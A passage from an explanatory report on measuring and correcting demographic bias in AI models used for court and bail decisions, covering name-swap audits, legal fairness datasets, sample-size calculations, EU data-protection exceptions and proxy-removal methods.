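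More accurate models had a greater number of statistically significant biases, and more inconsistent models had fewer. Hu and colleagues suggest that models which learn the patterns in real sentencing also learn its inequities. Part of the correlation may arise because random variation makes bias harder to detect. Suppose two models each add one month for poor defendants, but the second model's answers also vary at random by a year. The extra month is easy to detect in the first model and may not be significant in the second, although it is the same size in both. A count of significant effects does not measure how large the effects are.

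The models were poor at predicting sentences. Their average error was about 65 months, and they were generally much harsher than the real courts, so even the comparison of accuracy needs care. Neither newer nor larger models were less biased.

The authors acknowledge that the results may not carry over to other legal systems or to later models. They tested mostly small and medium-sized models without extended reasoning, though one reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek did not do significantly better. All the models were released between January 2024 and January 2025, a range too short to show whether models released in 2026 have the same biases. The authors also did not systematically test other prompts, such as asking a model to reason step by step or giving it relevant legal documents.

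### Checking debt claims in Los Angeles

The results are very different for a tool that checks facts instead of choosing a sentence. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, built one for the Superior Court of Los Angeles. A default judgment is a ruling for the claimant made because the defendant has not responded. In the court's debt collection cases, only 6% of defendants respond, and staff have about four minutes per case to check more than a dozen requirements.

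The tool uses the model GPT-4.1. For each requirement, it finds the relevant pages and copies out the quotations and tables that bear on it. A program then checks that each one appears in the file and discards any it cannot find. After this check, the model answers "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied", with the quotations attached for a human reviewer.

To test for bias, the researchers replaced the defendant's name throughout the files of 155 cases. They ran each case eight times, with names typical of Asian, Black, Hispanic and white men and women. Average accuracy differed between groups by at most 0.0076, or less than one requirement in a hundred. Statistical tests ruled out an average difference of more than 0.02. The researchers judged accuracy against new annotations by law students, so copying any bias in the court's past decisions would not have raised the tool's measured accuracy.

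Worledge and colleagues think that factual requirements and quotations leave less room for bias. For example, the claimant must sue within four years of the last payment. If the file dates that payment to 4 December 2022, the defendant's name is irrelevant to whether the claim is in time. The right length for a prison sentence can't be looked up in this way, so associations with a name have more room to influence it. The debt buyer also supplies most of the file, so it contains little of the defendant's own way of speaking.

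A comparison with JudiFair cannot prove this explanation, because the two studies used different models, facts and measures. *When Names Change Verdicts* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) offers a closer test. It used short cases from ten fields, such as lending and criminal justice, and copies that changed the name, the source of a claim or the phrasing. Models first decided the cases freely, then only extracted facts while a fixed rule made the decision. With the fixed rule, the changes affected fewer decisions for seven of nine models. But a fixed rule cannot help if the model extracts different facts from equivalent files, and for GPT-5.2 the share of changed decisions rose from 3.7% to 6.2%.

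The debt study also doesn't rule out unequal harm. A tool could be equally accurate for two groups while wrongly approving claims against one and wrongly rejecting claims against the other. Worledge and colleagues changed only names, and they say that addresses and transaction patterns still need testing. Those are the most obvious proxies in a debt file, because a card statement shows where someone shops and the address may be in a segregated neighbourhood.

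### A Czech divorce with and without names

In *Gender Bias in LLMs*, Harašta, Vašina and colleagues (2026) gave four models a question with more room for judgement, asking how parents divorcing under Czech law should divide their children's time. In each version of the case, one parent had one of nine problems, such as clinical depression, heavy drinking or violence towards the other parent. The parents were called Adam and Eve in half of the versions and Parent1 and Parent2 in the rest. Each model received every version 20 times.

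Eve took parental leave and earns less than Adam, so a gap between them could have a cause other than sex. Because the neutral version has the same difference in circumstances, subtracting its gap gives a rough estimate of the effect of the names. These figures, calculated from the published averages, compare the time each parent received when that parent had the problem.

| Model | Eve's share minus Adam's | Parent2's share minus Parent1's | Effect of the names |
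|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 4 points | −1 point | 5 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18 points | 3 points | 15 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8 points | 3 points | 5 points |
| Llama 3.3 | 3 points | 3 points | 0 points |

All four models gave Eve more time than Adam, but for Llama 3.3 the gap was just as large without names. Even in the neutral version, parental leave and a lower income may suggest a mother, so subtracting its result may understate the effect of sex.

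The figure for Claude Haiku 4.5 looks suspicious. When the problem was violence towards the other parent, the model gave Adam a 27% share of the time, Eve 68% and Parent2 30%. Eve's and Parent2's shares add up to 98%, as they do for controlling behaviour towards the children (60% and 38%). Perhaps the model sometimes reported the other parent's share by mistake. This would be hard to check, because the researchers generally did not keep the raw answers.

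Harašta and colleagues call their results preliminary and did not test them for statistical significance. Czech law treats mothers and fathers alike, but in 2024 mothers received sole custody in 64.5% of cases, so a model that favours Eve may be reflecting what courts do. In that case, it would be a better guide to a parent's chances than to what the law requires.

### Comparing real cases

Researchers can also compare a model's performance on real cases from different groups, without altering the files. *HALF* (Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models in nine areas of use, including law. In the legal test, the models had to match cases from the European Court of Human Rights with articles of the European Convention on Human Rights. The researchers compared F1 scores by the state the applicant was suing and by the applicant's sex and age.

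The applicant's sex made little difference, but the state mattered more. GPT-4.1 averaged 60.2 across groups of states and scored 53.8 on its worst group. For the reasoning model o4-mini, the scores were 52.6 and 42.0. Three small LLaMA models had much lower scores and smaller gaps. The smallest, LLaMA-1B, averaged 12.3 and scored 9.8 on its worst group.

Mekky and colleagues suggest that greater legal ability may make models more sensitive to demographic attributes. The figures support this only weakly, since a model that scores 12 has little room for a large gap. LLaMA-1B's worst score was 20% below its average, compared with 11% for GPT-4.1. The groups also contain different cases. If complaints against some states involve articles that are harder to identify, a model can score lower on those complaints without being influenced by the state's name.

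### Tests on newer models

Basu and Chakraborty tested 11 models, including some released in 2026, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5. Swapping names or other demographic details changed 3.7% of decisions in criminal justice and 0.9% in other legal cases. Trivial edits, such as different punctuation, changed about 5% of decisions, so the effect of the demographic swaps was no larger than random variation. But each model decided only ten pairs of cases for each field and type of swap, so the study could easily have missed a bias in one model.

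They also wrote cases from the charges, ages and criminal records in ProPublica's COMPAS data and tested GPT-5.2 on them. Demographic swaps changed 7.5% of 200 decisions (margin of error 4.6% to 12.0%), so this too could be noise. Attributing the risk assessment to a different source changed 14% of 50 decisions. These rates count changes in either direction, so they measure inconsistency rather than bias.

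Wu (2026), in *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, tested 20 models, including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, as simulated jurors in 500 invented American criminal cases. The prompt gave each juror a background and political views, and the jurors were generally harsher towards defendants whose backgrounds were opposite to their own. This result may show only that the models can imitate a biased juror. It does not show how they would treat the same defendants without an assigned character.

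Models do not always share the weaknesses of human judges. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave the older GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 American federal judges had already decided in an experiment. A sympathetic but legally irrelevant portrayal of the defendant influenced the judges, while GPT-4o ignored it and followed precedent. The result is encouraging for this one fact, but it is little evidence that a model would also ignore a name or a dialect.

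### What can swapping a word show?

When two files differ only in a name and the model reliably gives different answers, the name caused the difference. This is much stronger evidence than a gap between groups of real cases, which may differ in many other ways. To check that the difference is reliable, the auditor should run the unchanged file several times, because models can give different answers to identical prompts even at temperature 0. JudiFair's inconsistency measure includes any such random changes, but its bias measure is less affected because they tend to cancel out.

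Even a reliable effect can be hard to interpret. A name may suggest age or social class as well as race. Adding "Defendant is heterosexual" to a judgment may draw attention to something that would never appear in a real file. Some swaps also contradict the rest of the file. JudiFair's prompt includes an instruction to follow the altered sentence when this happens, and no real case would contain such an instruction.

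If the answer stays the same, the auditor knows only that changing this cue made no detectable difference in these files. The rest of the text may still reveal the defendant's group, just as the other 100 weak facts in the earlier example would if one were changed. A name is usually a stronger clue than any one of those facts, but a file with a new name can still contain the old address, school and dialect.

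A model can also pass every name test and still produce unequal results. Suppose it adds two months to the sentence of anyone without a steady job, and that 60% of Group A and 20% of Group B have no steady job. Changing the name never changes the sentence, yet defendants in Group A receive 0.8 months more on average. Name swaps can provide evidence of direct discrimination, but this would be indirect discrimination. To find it, the auditor has to compare the two groups' sentences or change the defendant's employment status in the case file.

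Changing the job listed in a case file would show that the model uses employment, but not whether it uses employment as a proxy for group membership. Some proxies are also difficult to change. An auditor can easily replace an address, but rewriting a statement in another dialect may change its meaning, and no simple edit can remove the effect of heavier policing from a criminal record.

Developers can also use altered copies as training data, although a small collection of judgments limits the variety of cases they can copy. An audit works best when it combines methods. Swapping names, addresses and dialect can identify cues that affect the model's answer, and comparing real cases can reveal gaps that no single swap explains.

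## Why is it hard to collect enough counter-examples to train a fair legal model?

An audit can show that a model relies on a name, a dialect or a postcode, but the developer still has to train the model to rely on something else. To do that, she needs counter-examples, which are real cases where the usual link between a group or its proxies and the outcome does not hold. Suppose a court has these records of eight released defendants.

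| Defendants | Live in | Missed an earlier court date | Missed the trial date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | East | yes | yes |
| 4 | West | no | no |

A program that adds up weights can fit these records perfectly by putting all the weight on living in East, all of it on the earlier missed date, or some on each. The records give no reason to prefer one of these models over another. If the program splits the weight equally, a new defendant from East who has never missed a court date will score 0.50, while someone from West with the same clean record will score 0.

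Then a ninth defendant, who lives in East and has a clean record, appears for trial. To fit the data perfectly, the model must now give her a score of 0, so it must put no weight on living in East and all the weight on the earlier missed date. The same model also fits a tenth defendant, who lives in West, missed an earlier date and then misses trial.

Counter-examples help only if the data includes the factor that better explains the outcome. In the hardship example, the court's records included many low-risk northerners, but the model could not learn from them because nobody had recorded who had experienced the hardship.

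In *On the Interplay between Fairness and Explainability*, Brandl, Bugliarello and Chalkidis (2023) removed the counter-examples from a dataset to see what a model would learn without them. They trained a language model to identify people's occupations from short biographies of nurses, psychologists, surgeons, dentists and physicians. In one version of the data, all the nurses and psychologists were women, and all the surgeons, dentists and physicians were men. The model's F1 score was 0 out of 100 for male nurses and 14.8 for female surgeons. When the researchers trained it on equal numbers of men and women in each occupation, the scores were 76.9 and 73.9.

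The balanced data contained only about 150 male nurses, so a modest number of counter-examples can be enough when the text also describes the person's work. Their share of the data also matters. The original data had the same male nurses but nearly ten times as many female nurses, and some models trained on it scored up to 25% lower on male nurses and female surgeons than on female nurses and male surgeons.

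### How many cases does it take?

A developer also has to check whether a gap between groups is real, and for this the number of cases matters a great deal. Suppose that 10% of one group and 15% of another miss their trial dates. A standard formula gives the number of cases, n, that she needs from each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The value 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, the chance of reporting a gap when there is none, and 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, the chance of detecting the gap if it exists. The term in square brackets measures how much outcomes vary within the groups, and the denominator is the square of the gap. With rates of 10% and 15%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.2175 / 0.0025, or about 680 cases per group.

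If one group makes up only 1% of all cases, the court needs about 68,000 cases to find 680 from that group. Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of cases needed, because the gap is squared in the calculation.

| Rates in the two groups | Cases per group | Total cases if one group is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | 200 | 20,000 |
| 10% and 15% | 680 | 68,000 |
| 10% and 12.5% | 2,500 | 250,000 |
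| 10% and 11% | 14,700 | 1,470,000 |

These totals are somewhat too high if the developer compares the small group with everyone else, because the large group's rate then varies very little by chance. If the rate is 15% in the small group and 10% in the large one, she would need about 400 cases from the small group and 40,000 in all. But she usually wants to compare similar cases. If only a third of the cases are thefts, she needs three times as many in total to compare thefts alone.

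Combining characteristics often produces groups that make up only 1% of cases. If 10% of defendants are women and 10% belong to a minority, only about 1% are minority women, unless the two characteristics are linked. A model may learn a strong reason from far fewer than 680 examples, as it did with the male nurses, but with so few, the developer would have trouble confirming that a moderate gap had disappeared.

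### What do the legal collections contain?

Chalkidis, Pasini and colleagues (2022), in *FairLex*, assembled four collections of cases for testing whether legal models work equally well for different groups.

| Court | Cases | What the model predicts | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Court of Human Rights | 11,000 | Which articles the state violated | State sued; applicant's sex and age |
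| US Supreme Court | 9,262 | The legal topic | Type of respondent; liberal or conservative ruling |
| Swiss Federal Supreme Court | over 85,000 | Whether the claim succeeds | Language, region, area of law |
| Chinese criminal courts | about 100,000 | Length of the sentence, in six bands | Defendant's sex; region |

None of the four collections identifies people's ethnicity, religion or disability. The largest, the Chinese collection, has 80,000 training cases, of which 6,048 have a female defendant. Zhejiang province supplied 4,160 of the training cases. If women's share is the same there as elsewhere, only about 310 of those cases have a female defendant, which is too few to detect a difference between rates of 10% and 15%. Separating the cases by crime would leave even fewer in each group.

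European cases about discrimination are even scarcer. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag, 2026) used a version of the same 11,000 judgments. In that version, 141 of the 9,000 training cases and 16 of the 1,000 test cases are labelled with Article 14, which bans discrimination. Article 9, which protects religious freedom, has 41 training cases and five test cases.

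El Kacemi and her co-authors placed 136 of the 1,000 test documents in their ethnicity group. If a model made errors in 15% of those documents and 10% of the rest, a statistical test on a sample of that size would detect the gap only about one time in three. The error rate in the ethnicity group would have to be about 20% for the chance of detection to reach the usual target of 80%.

### Missing and guessed characteristics

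Even these counts depend on guesses, because judgments seldom list the applicant's characteristics in a fixed place. Chalkidis and colleagues could infer sex from pronouns and other gendered words in 5,694 of the 9,000 European training cases. They calculated age from the birth year, which the text included in 6,277 cases. The legal test by Mekky and colleagues follows the same protocol, so its comparisons by sex and age have the same limits.

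El Kacemi and colleagues put a document in the ethnicity group if it contained at least one of 23 keywords, such as "Roma", "Kurdish" or "refugee". They left out nationalities such as "British", because nearly every judgment mentions the state that the applicant is suing. When they replaced the keyword search with a program that recognises names of groups, the ethnicity group shrank from 136 documents to 59. For gender, 931 documents contained a keyword and 69 did not, but this split does not compare women with men. The researchers acknowledge that a keyword search can miss cases that involve a group and include cases that don't.

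Wrong guesses about people's group membership make real gaps between groups look smaller. Suppose the true rates are 10% and 15% in two groups of equal size, and the guess is wrong for 20% of people in each. The apparent rates are then 11% and 14%. The apparent gap is 3 points instead of 5, and the number of cases needed to detect it rises from about 680 per group to about 1,900.

### Outcomes that nobody observed

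Some counter-examples never enter the records because an earlier decision prevented the outcome. This is the selective labels problem, which also arose in the Dane County trial.

Suppose 100 defendants in East and 100 in West have missed an earlier court date, and 60 in each area would appear for trial if released. A judge who distrusts people from East releases 80 defendants from West but only 10 from East. If the judge picks them at random within each area, the court's records will show about 48 defendants from West who appeared and only six from East. At that rate, the judge would have to see 6,800 such defendants from East for the court to record 680 outcomes. If a model then advises detention in East, the court will still not learn whether the detained defendants would have appeared.

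The released defendants may also differ from the detained ones in ways that are not in the file. If the judge releases the ten easterners whose families came to court, and all ten appear, the records will make it look as if easterners with a missed date always come back, when only 60% would. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull's use of lenient judges helps with this problem, but only in courts that assign cases to judges nearly at random.

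Collections of judgments also leave out disputes that never reached the court. Chalkidis and colleagues note that the supreme courts of the United States and Switzerland generally hear only controversial or complex cases that lower courts have not resolved well enough. The Swiss court often examines only a small part of the earlier decision. If someone from a disadvantaged group wins a routine case and the other side accepts the ruling, that case would make a good counter-example but will probably never reach either court.

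Selection can also create links that do not exist among ordinary cases. If people from Group A can afford to appeal only when their claims are very strong, they will win more often in the supreme court than people from Group B, even though no judge favours them. A model trained on the court's records may then predict success for weak claims from Group A.

### Rulings that recorded the wrong outcome

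A biased decision can cause a counter-example to be recorded as another example of the usual pattern. In the earlier hiring case, managers hired 400 of 1,000 men and 200 of 1,000 equally qualified women. If the men's rate was right, the company should have hired 200 more women, who appear in its records as rejections. Ten times as many records from the same managers would contain ten times as many wrong labels. Court rulings pose the same difficulty. Chalkidis and colleagues accept that their labels are judges' interpretations of one legal system, which are somewhat subjective in any non-trivial case.

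In *Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation*, Kim, Mitchell and Wang (2026) developed a way to check how much one person's prediction depends on suspect labels. They change a few labels in the training data, retrain the model and see whether its prediction for that person changes. They can't test every combination, because there are more than 10³³ ways to choose ten labels from 10,000, so they start with the labels likely to have the most influence.

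In a model fitted by least squares, each prediction is a weighted sum of the training labels:

prediction = z₁y₁ + z₂y₂ + … + zₙyₙ

Each y is a past outcome, recorded as 0 or 1, and each z depends on the features of the past cases and the new one. Changing a y therefore changes the prediction by exactly the corresponding z. Neural networks have no such simple formula, so Kim and colleagues use this one as an approximation. They combine it with a measure of how similarly the network processes the past case and the new one.

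The formula also explains why biased labels do more damage in small groups. If a model averages the outcomes of five similar cases, and the court refused three of them, it predicts a 60% chance of refusal. Correcting one refusal lowers the prediction to 40%. With 500 similar cases, the same correction would lower it by only 0.2 percentage points.

In tests on more than 1,100 people from seven standard fairness datasets, Kim and colleagues' method could alter a prediction by changing only a small share of the training labels. This shows that the prediction was fragile, but someone who knows the old cases would have to judge whether any of the changed labels was wrong.

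### Changing law

Old cases can teach a model rules that no longer apply. A 1977 American ruling on pregnancy and employment would have followed *General Electric v. Gilbert*, which Congress reversed the next year. A developer who keeps such rulings trains the model on superseded law, but discarding them leaves her with fewer cases from groups that were already small.

In FairLex, the US Supreme Court training cases run from 1946 to 1982 and the test cases from 1991 to 2016. The training set has about 200 cases a year, so a group that made up 1% of them would appear in two cases a year. Collecting 680 cases from that group would take 340 years.

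Chalkidis and colleagues checked whether models did worse on groups whose mix of outcomes had changed most between the training and test periods, and found that they generally did not. But the check considers only how often each label occurs, so it would not detect a change if a court began to decide the same facts differently while finding as many violations as before.

### May a developer collect sensitive data?

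An organisation can ask people for their characteristics instead of guessing them, but European data protection law restricts how the organisation may use the answers. Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing "special categories" of personal data unless an exception applies. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a*, these include ethnic origin, religious beliefs, political opinions, trade-union membership, health, sexual orientation, and genetic and some biometric data. Sex and age are not on the list, so a developer can use them under the ordinary data protection rules.

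The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI systems, contains an exception for finding and correcting bias. The exception originally covered only companies and public bodies that develop high-risk systems, a class that includes many tools for courts and police. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced it with a wider one, Article 4a. The new exception also covers organisations that use high-risk systems without developing them, and those that develop or use other AI systems.

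An organisation may process the data only if this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would be inadequate for the purpose. It must pseudonymise the data, limit and document access, and record why it needed them. It may not share them with other parties, and it must delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. The National Law Review reported that, while the proposal was under discussion, the EU's data protection bodies asked for the exception to stay strictly necessary and clearly limited.

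Developers can already use the exception, although most duties for high-risk systems in areas such as justice do not apply until 2 December 2027. The regulation allows the newly covered organisations to use the exception but does not oblige them to look for bias.

Article 4a makes it easier to audit a single system, but it does little to increase the number of counter-examples. Ten courts with 68 cases each from a small minority would together have the 680 they need, but the ban on access by other parties appears to prevent them from simply pooling the sensitive data. The duty to delete the data means the next developer may have to collect it again. The exception for processing data also doesn't help a court that never asked about ethnicity.

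A separate proposal to amend the GDPR would add an exception for developing and operating AI, as Agence Europe's *European Commission amends GDPR to authorise wider use of personal data* reports. On 1 July 2026 it still had to go through the legislative process, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026). The proposed text, reproduced by the dentists' association CED (2026), would require developers to take measures to avoid collecting special categories of data. The exception therefore seems meant for sensitive data that end up in a training set by accident, and would not help someone who needs to collect them deliberately.

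### Altered copies as training data

Article 4a requires a developer to consider synthetic data first, so she might try to manufacture the missing cases. The simplest way is to copy each real case and switch the protected characteristic. *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues, 2026) defines such a counterfactual copy as identical in every other feature. If the developer gives each copy the same outcome as the original and trains on both, the protected characteristic no longer predicts anything.

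Adding copies of defendants with only the group changed leaves the proxies as predictive as before. In the hardship example, suppose the court copies every defendant and changes A to B or B to A in the copy. Each postcode then has equal numbers from both groups, so a model gives group membership no weight. But the copies have the same postcodes and outcomes as the originals, so the weight for living in the North is 7.2 points, the same as when the court deleted the group column. For a model of this kind, training on such copies has the same effect as deleting the characteristic but takes more work.

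A developer could change more than one word in the text of a case. To make a Roma applicant a member of the majority, she might also change the settlement where he lives, the school his children attend and what the police said to him. But each change makes the copy less like the case the court decided, and at some point the original ruling no longer applies. Nobody knows how the judges would have ruled on the new facts, or how they should have ruled.

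Training on altered copies of cases requires a correct answer for every copy. The audits that altered one fact at a time didn't need one, since they only checked whether the model's answer changed. If a biased judge gave the original applicant too little, a copy with the same ruling repeats the mistake for another group. When the hiring company adds a copy of each of its 2,000 applicants with the sex switched, the hiring rate becomes 30% for both men and women. If the managers should have hired 40% of both, a model trained on this data will reject good candidates of either sex.

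Sometimes the characteristic is part of the claim. If a woman seeks asylum because her government persecutes converts to Christianity, a copy that makes her a follower of the state religion describes a different case. Many of the 141 Article 14 cases would pose the same problem, since the applicants complain that they were treated differently because of who they are. Even where the switch leaves the claim unchanged, the copies add no new facts. Ten versions of each Article 14 case would give the developer 1,410 documents but only 141 disputes to learn from.

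### Fairness-aware training on court cases

If new cases are unavailable, a developer can change how the model learns from the existing ones. Chalkidis and colleagues tested four such methods on the FairLex collections, and also tried training on equal numbers of cases from each group. One of the four methods, group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), gives more weight to whichever group the model is currently predicting worst. Suppose two groups start with equal weights, and the model's average error, or loss, is 0.5 for one and 1.0 for the other. The method multiplies each group's weight by *e* raised to the power of that group's loss, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. The weights become 38% and 62%, so the next round of training does more to reduce the second group's errors.

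The other three methods add a penalty. V-REx penalises differences between the groups' losses, and invariant risk minimisation has a similar aim. Adversarial removal trains a second model to predict the group from the main model's internal calculations, and penalises the main model when the prediction is correct.

Group DRO produced very different results depending on the court and the groups. The table compares F1 scores under ordinary training and group DRO.

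| Groups | Average, ordinary → group DRO | Worst group, ordinary → group DRO |
|---|---|---|
| State sued (European court) | 53.2 → 55.0 | 44.9 → 49.8 |
| Applicant's sex (European court) | 57.5 → 56.3 | 54.4 → 55.0 |
| Applicant's age (European court) | 54.1 → 52.6 | 46.2 → 44.3 |
| Language (Swiss court) | 67.8 → 70.5 | 65.0 → 69.9 |
| Area of law (Swiss court) | 69.4 → 57.5 | 56.9 → 52.6 |
| Defendant's sex (Chinese courts) | 60.2 → 59.2 | 60.1 → 57.9 |

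The method raised every group's score for the Swiss languages. For the areas of law, it narrowed the gaps mainly by making the model much worse on the areas it had handled well, and it also lowered the worst score. No method was consistently best. Chalkidis and colleagues point out that such methods had raised the worst group's score in controlled experiments. They attribute the failure on court records to the uneven representation of both groups and outcomes, and to changes in their proportions over time.

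Brandl and colleagues used 4,500 of the European judgments, each concerning one of five common articles. Ordinary training gave almost equal F1 scores for cases against Eastern European states (83.1) and other states (83.3), so there was little gap to close. All four correction methods they tried widened it, to between 0.5 and 3.0 points, although two improved the scores for both groups. If the 500 test cases had the same mix as the training data, only about 100 were against states outside Eastern Europe, so a few cases could account for the change.

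A fifth method replaces words that reveal the group with neutral ones. It could not be used on the judgments because places and organisations throughout a judgment can reveal the state. It was the only method that worked on the version of the biographies without male nurses, where it raised the score for male nurses from 0 to 61.5. Group DRO left that score at 0 because it had no examples of male nurses to give more weight to.

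The neutral wording was less successful with the original biographies. It made a person's sex harder for another model to recover, cutting that model's accuracy from 93.2% to 65.4%, but the gap between performance scores for men and women grew from 2.0 points to 4.2.

### A penalty on stereotypes

El Kacemi and colleagues tried to weaken stereotypes inside LegalBERT, a language model trained on legal text. According to a theory in psychology, people stereotype groups along two dimensions, warmth and competence. The researchers chose 38 pairs of words with opposite meanings on these dimensions and penalized the model during training whenever it represented the two words in a pair too similarly. They trained the model five times with the penalty and five times without it, each time from a different random starting point.

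The results are averages over the seven articles with more than 37 test cases, which excludes Article 14. The error-rate gap is either the gap in true positive rates or the gap in false positive rates, whichever is larger.

| Gap between documents with and without keywords | Ordinary training | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Gender, rate of positive predictions | 14.9 points | 15.6 points |
| Gender, error rates | 21.6 points | 19.3 points |
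| Ethnicity, rate of positive predictions | 11.9 points | 11.7 points |
| Ethnicity, error rates | 18.5 points | 20.3 points |

Before the experiment, the researchers decided that a fall of 5 points in the gap in positive predictions would be a meaningful improvement. No result came close to that. A more conventional version, which used pairs such as "man" and "woman", did not reduce the gender gap either. The penalty changed which words appeared to drive the model's predictions, but it also made those explanations less reliable. An auditor who looked only at the explanations might have thought the model's treatment of the groups had changed too.

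Some of the gap in positive predictions may not be due to bias. Refugees and other applicants probably bring different kinds of complaint, so even a perfectly accurate model would predict some articles more often for one group. The gap in error rates is better evidence of bias, but it is based on very few documents. Article 10, on freedom of expression, has 77 test cases. If the ethnicity group makes up the same share of these as of the whole test set, its true positive rate is based on about ten cases.

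### Is scarcity to blame?

A shortage of cases may be one reason these methods failed, and the experiment with male nurses shows that it can be decisive. The European results are consistent with this explanation. Chalkidis and colleagues found a gap of about 17 points between groups of states when the model had to predict every article, including rare ones. Brandl and colleagues found almost no gap when they kept only five common articles. But they also used a larger model and a different selection of cases, so the rare articles may not fully explain the difference between the two results.

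Other results count against scarcity as a general cause. In FairLex, the smallest group had the lowest score for only four of the ten characteristics. The model did better on women than on men in the European cases, although it had far fewer examples of women. In the Swiss collection, public law had the most training cases but the lowest score, while penal law had fewer cases and the highest score. Chalkidis and colleagues report the dataset creators' suggestion that Swiss penal rulings are easier to predict because they are more uniform.

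El Kacemi and colleagues suggest that the penalty changed how the model represents individual words without changing the predictions that depend on them, and that the gaps may come from how courts have described different groups over several decades. They do not attribute their result to the number of cases. Their model also processed only the beginning and end of long judgments, up to 512 word fragments in total, and about 80% of the documents were longer than that. If the fact that explained a ruling was in the middle, the model never received it, and more counter-examples of the same kind would not have supplied it.

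## Which corrections reduce proxy effects, and are they lawful?

When more cases would not help, a developer can still change how much weight a model gives to its existing features. To do that, she usually needs data on the characteristic that the law requires her to ignore. Cofone (2019), in *Algorithmic Discrimination Is an Information Problem*, describes this as a paradox of American law. A developer must ignore race to avoid disparate treatment but consider it to avoid disparate impact, because other features will otherwise act as proxies for it.

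In *Reconciling Legal and Technical Approaches to Algorithmic Bias*, Xiang warns that the law may permit biased algorithms while prohibiting the methods that correct them. In 2019 the US Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed a rule that would have shielded housing algorithms from disparate impact claims if they used no protected characteristics or close proxies. A developer who used race to cancel proxy effects would presumably have lost that protection. The department dropped the provision from its final rule in 2020, but Xiang reports that fear of liability already discourages companies from measuring bias, let alone correcting it.

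### Training with the characteristic, then averaging it out

The economists Devin Pope and Justin Sydnor developed a method that uses the characteristic to fit the model but not to score individuals. Yang and Dobbie, in *Equal Protection Under Algorithms*, recommend it for bail decisions. It has three steps:

1. Fit the model with a column for group membership alongside the other features.
2. Keep the weights that the other features receive. By the omitted-variable formula, they no longer include a proxy effect for group, because group is now in the data.
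3. Score each new person on her own features, but enter the same value for group membership for everyone, namely the average.

Suppose a court scores 1,000 people from Group A and 1,000 from Group B for their risk of missing trial. In Group A, 80% have missed an earlier court date, compared with 20% in Group B. Everyone's risk starts at 10%. An earlier missed date adds 20 percentage points, and belonging to Group A adds another 10, for reasons the court does not record.

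| Model | Score without a missed date | Score with a missed date | Average, Group A | Average, Group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group used openly | A: 20%, B: 10% | A: 40%, B: 30% | 36% | 14% |
| Group deleted | 12% | 38% | 32.8% | 17.2% |
| Group averaged out | 15% | 35% | 31% | 19% |

With group deleted, a missed date is worth 26 points. Twenty are its own effect, and the other six are a proxy effect, because people with a missed date are 60 percentage points more likely to belong to Group A, and 0.6 × 10 = 6. Averaging removes those six points, but the groups' average scores still differ by 12 points because missed dates are more common in Group A.

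The correction makes the scores slightly less accurate. Of the people with a missed date, 38% will miss trial, but their corrected score is 35%. The total squared error rises from 341.2 to 343.0.

In this example, the correction changes no decisions. A court that detains everyone above 30% will detain the same people whether it deletes the group variable or averages it out, because both models rank people the same way. Decisions change only when a model has several features and some lose more weight than others.

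### What averaging cannot recover

The method removes the proxy effect of group membership, but it cannot supply a missing fact about a person. In the earlier hardship example, averaging out group membership gives everybody a score of 22%. Northerners are no longer disadvantaged by their address, but people with a 10% risk and people with a 40% risk now get the same score.

If the hardship itself makes people more likely to live in the North, the correction does even less. Postcode then keeps most of its weight after the developer adds group to the model, and Northerners without the hardship still get scores that are far too high.

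Averaging also doesn't help when a group needs a separate prediction. In the credit-score example, averaging out race would still overcharge Black borrowers, as deleting it did.

### The New York bail data

Yang and Dobbie tested the method on bail cases that began in New York City between November 2008 and November 2013. They used 264,379 cases of Black and white men whom judges had released, and predicted who would fail to appear in court. The features were similar to those of the Public Safety Assessment and included age, the current charge, previous convictions and previous failures to appear. All 11 features correlated with race.

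Leaving race out of the model changed the weights only a little. The largest change was for a drink-driving charge, which lowered the predicted risk by 6.4 points with race included and 7.2 points without it. Among white defendants, 12% faced such a charge, compared with 4% of Black defendants, so the charge was partly a proxy for being white. Being ten years older lowered the predicted risk by 2.6 points with race and 2.8 without. The weight on each previous failure to appear stayed at about 2.4 points.

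The researchers then simulated a court that releases the half of defendants with the lowest scores. Black men made up 76% of all defendants in the data.

| Model | Black share of those released | Released defendants who miss court |
|---|---|---|
| Race used openly | 63.6% | 8.35% |
| Race deleted | 69.5% | 8.38% |
| Race averaged out | 70.4% | 8.40% |
| Fitted to white defendants only | 70.3% | 8.42% |

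Deleting race produced most of the change, and averaging added only 0.9 points. Yang and Dobbie estimate that across the city, averaging would have released about 3,500 more Black defendants than deletion and led to 76 more failures to appear. In their sample, the difference is about 1,200 releases. The 0.9-point difference shrinks as the court releases more people, to 0.4 points at a 70% release rate and almost nothing at 90%.

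The proxy effects look modest in these data, although Yang and Dobbie call them substantial. The loss of accuracy is tiny partly because the model predicted poorly to begin with. Even with race included, it explained only 4.5% of the variation in who failed to appear. A model with more features could contain stronger proxies and lose more accuracy when a developer removes them.

Yang and Dobbie's second proposal, in the last row of the table, learns the weights from white defendants and applies them to everyone. They suggest it for cases where discriminatory policing has made Black defendants' records or rearrests unreliable. It corrects the weights but not the records. Suppose police record one arrest for every four offences by white people and one for every two by Black people. A model fitted to white defendants will treat a Black defendant's two arrests as a sign of eight offences, when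 he committed four. Yang and Dobbie acknowledge they know of no systematic way to correct such records. Their data also include only defendants whom judges released, so the weights may not hold for detained defendants.

### More complicated models

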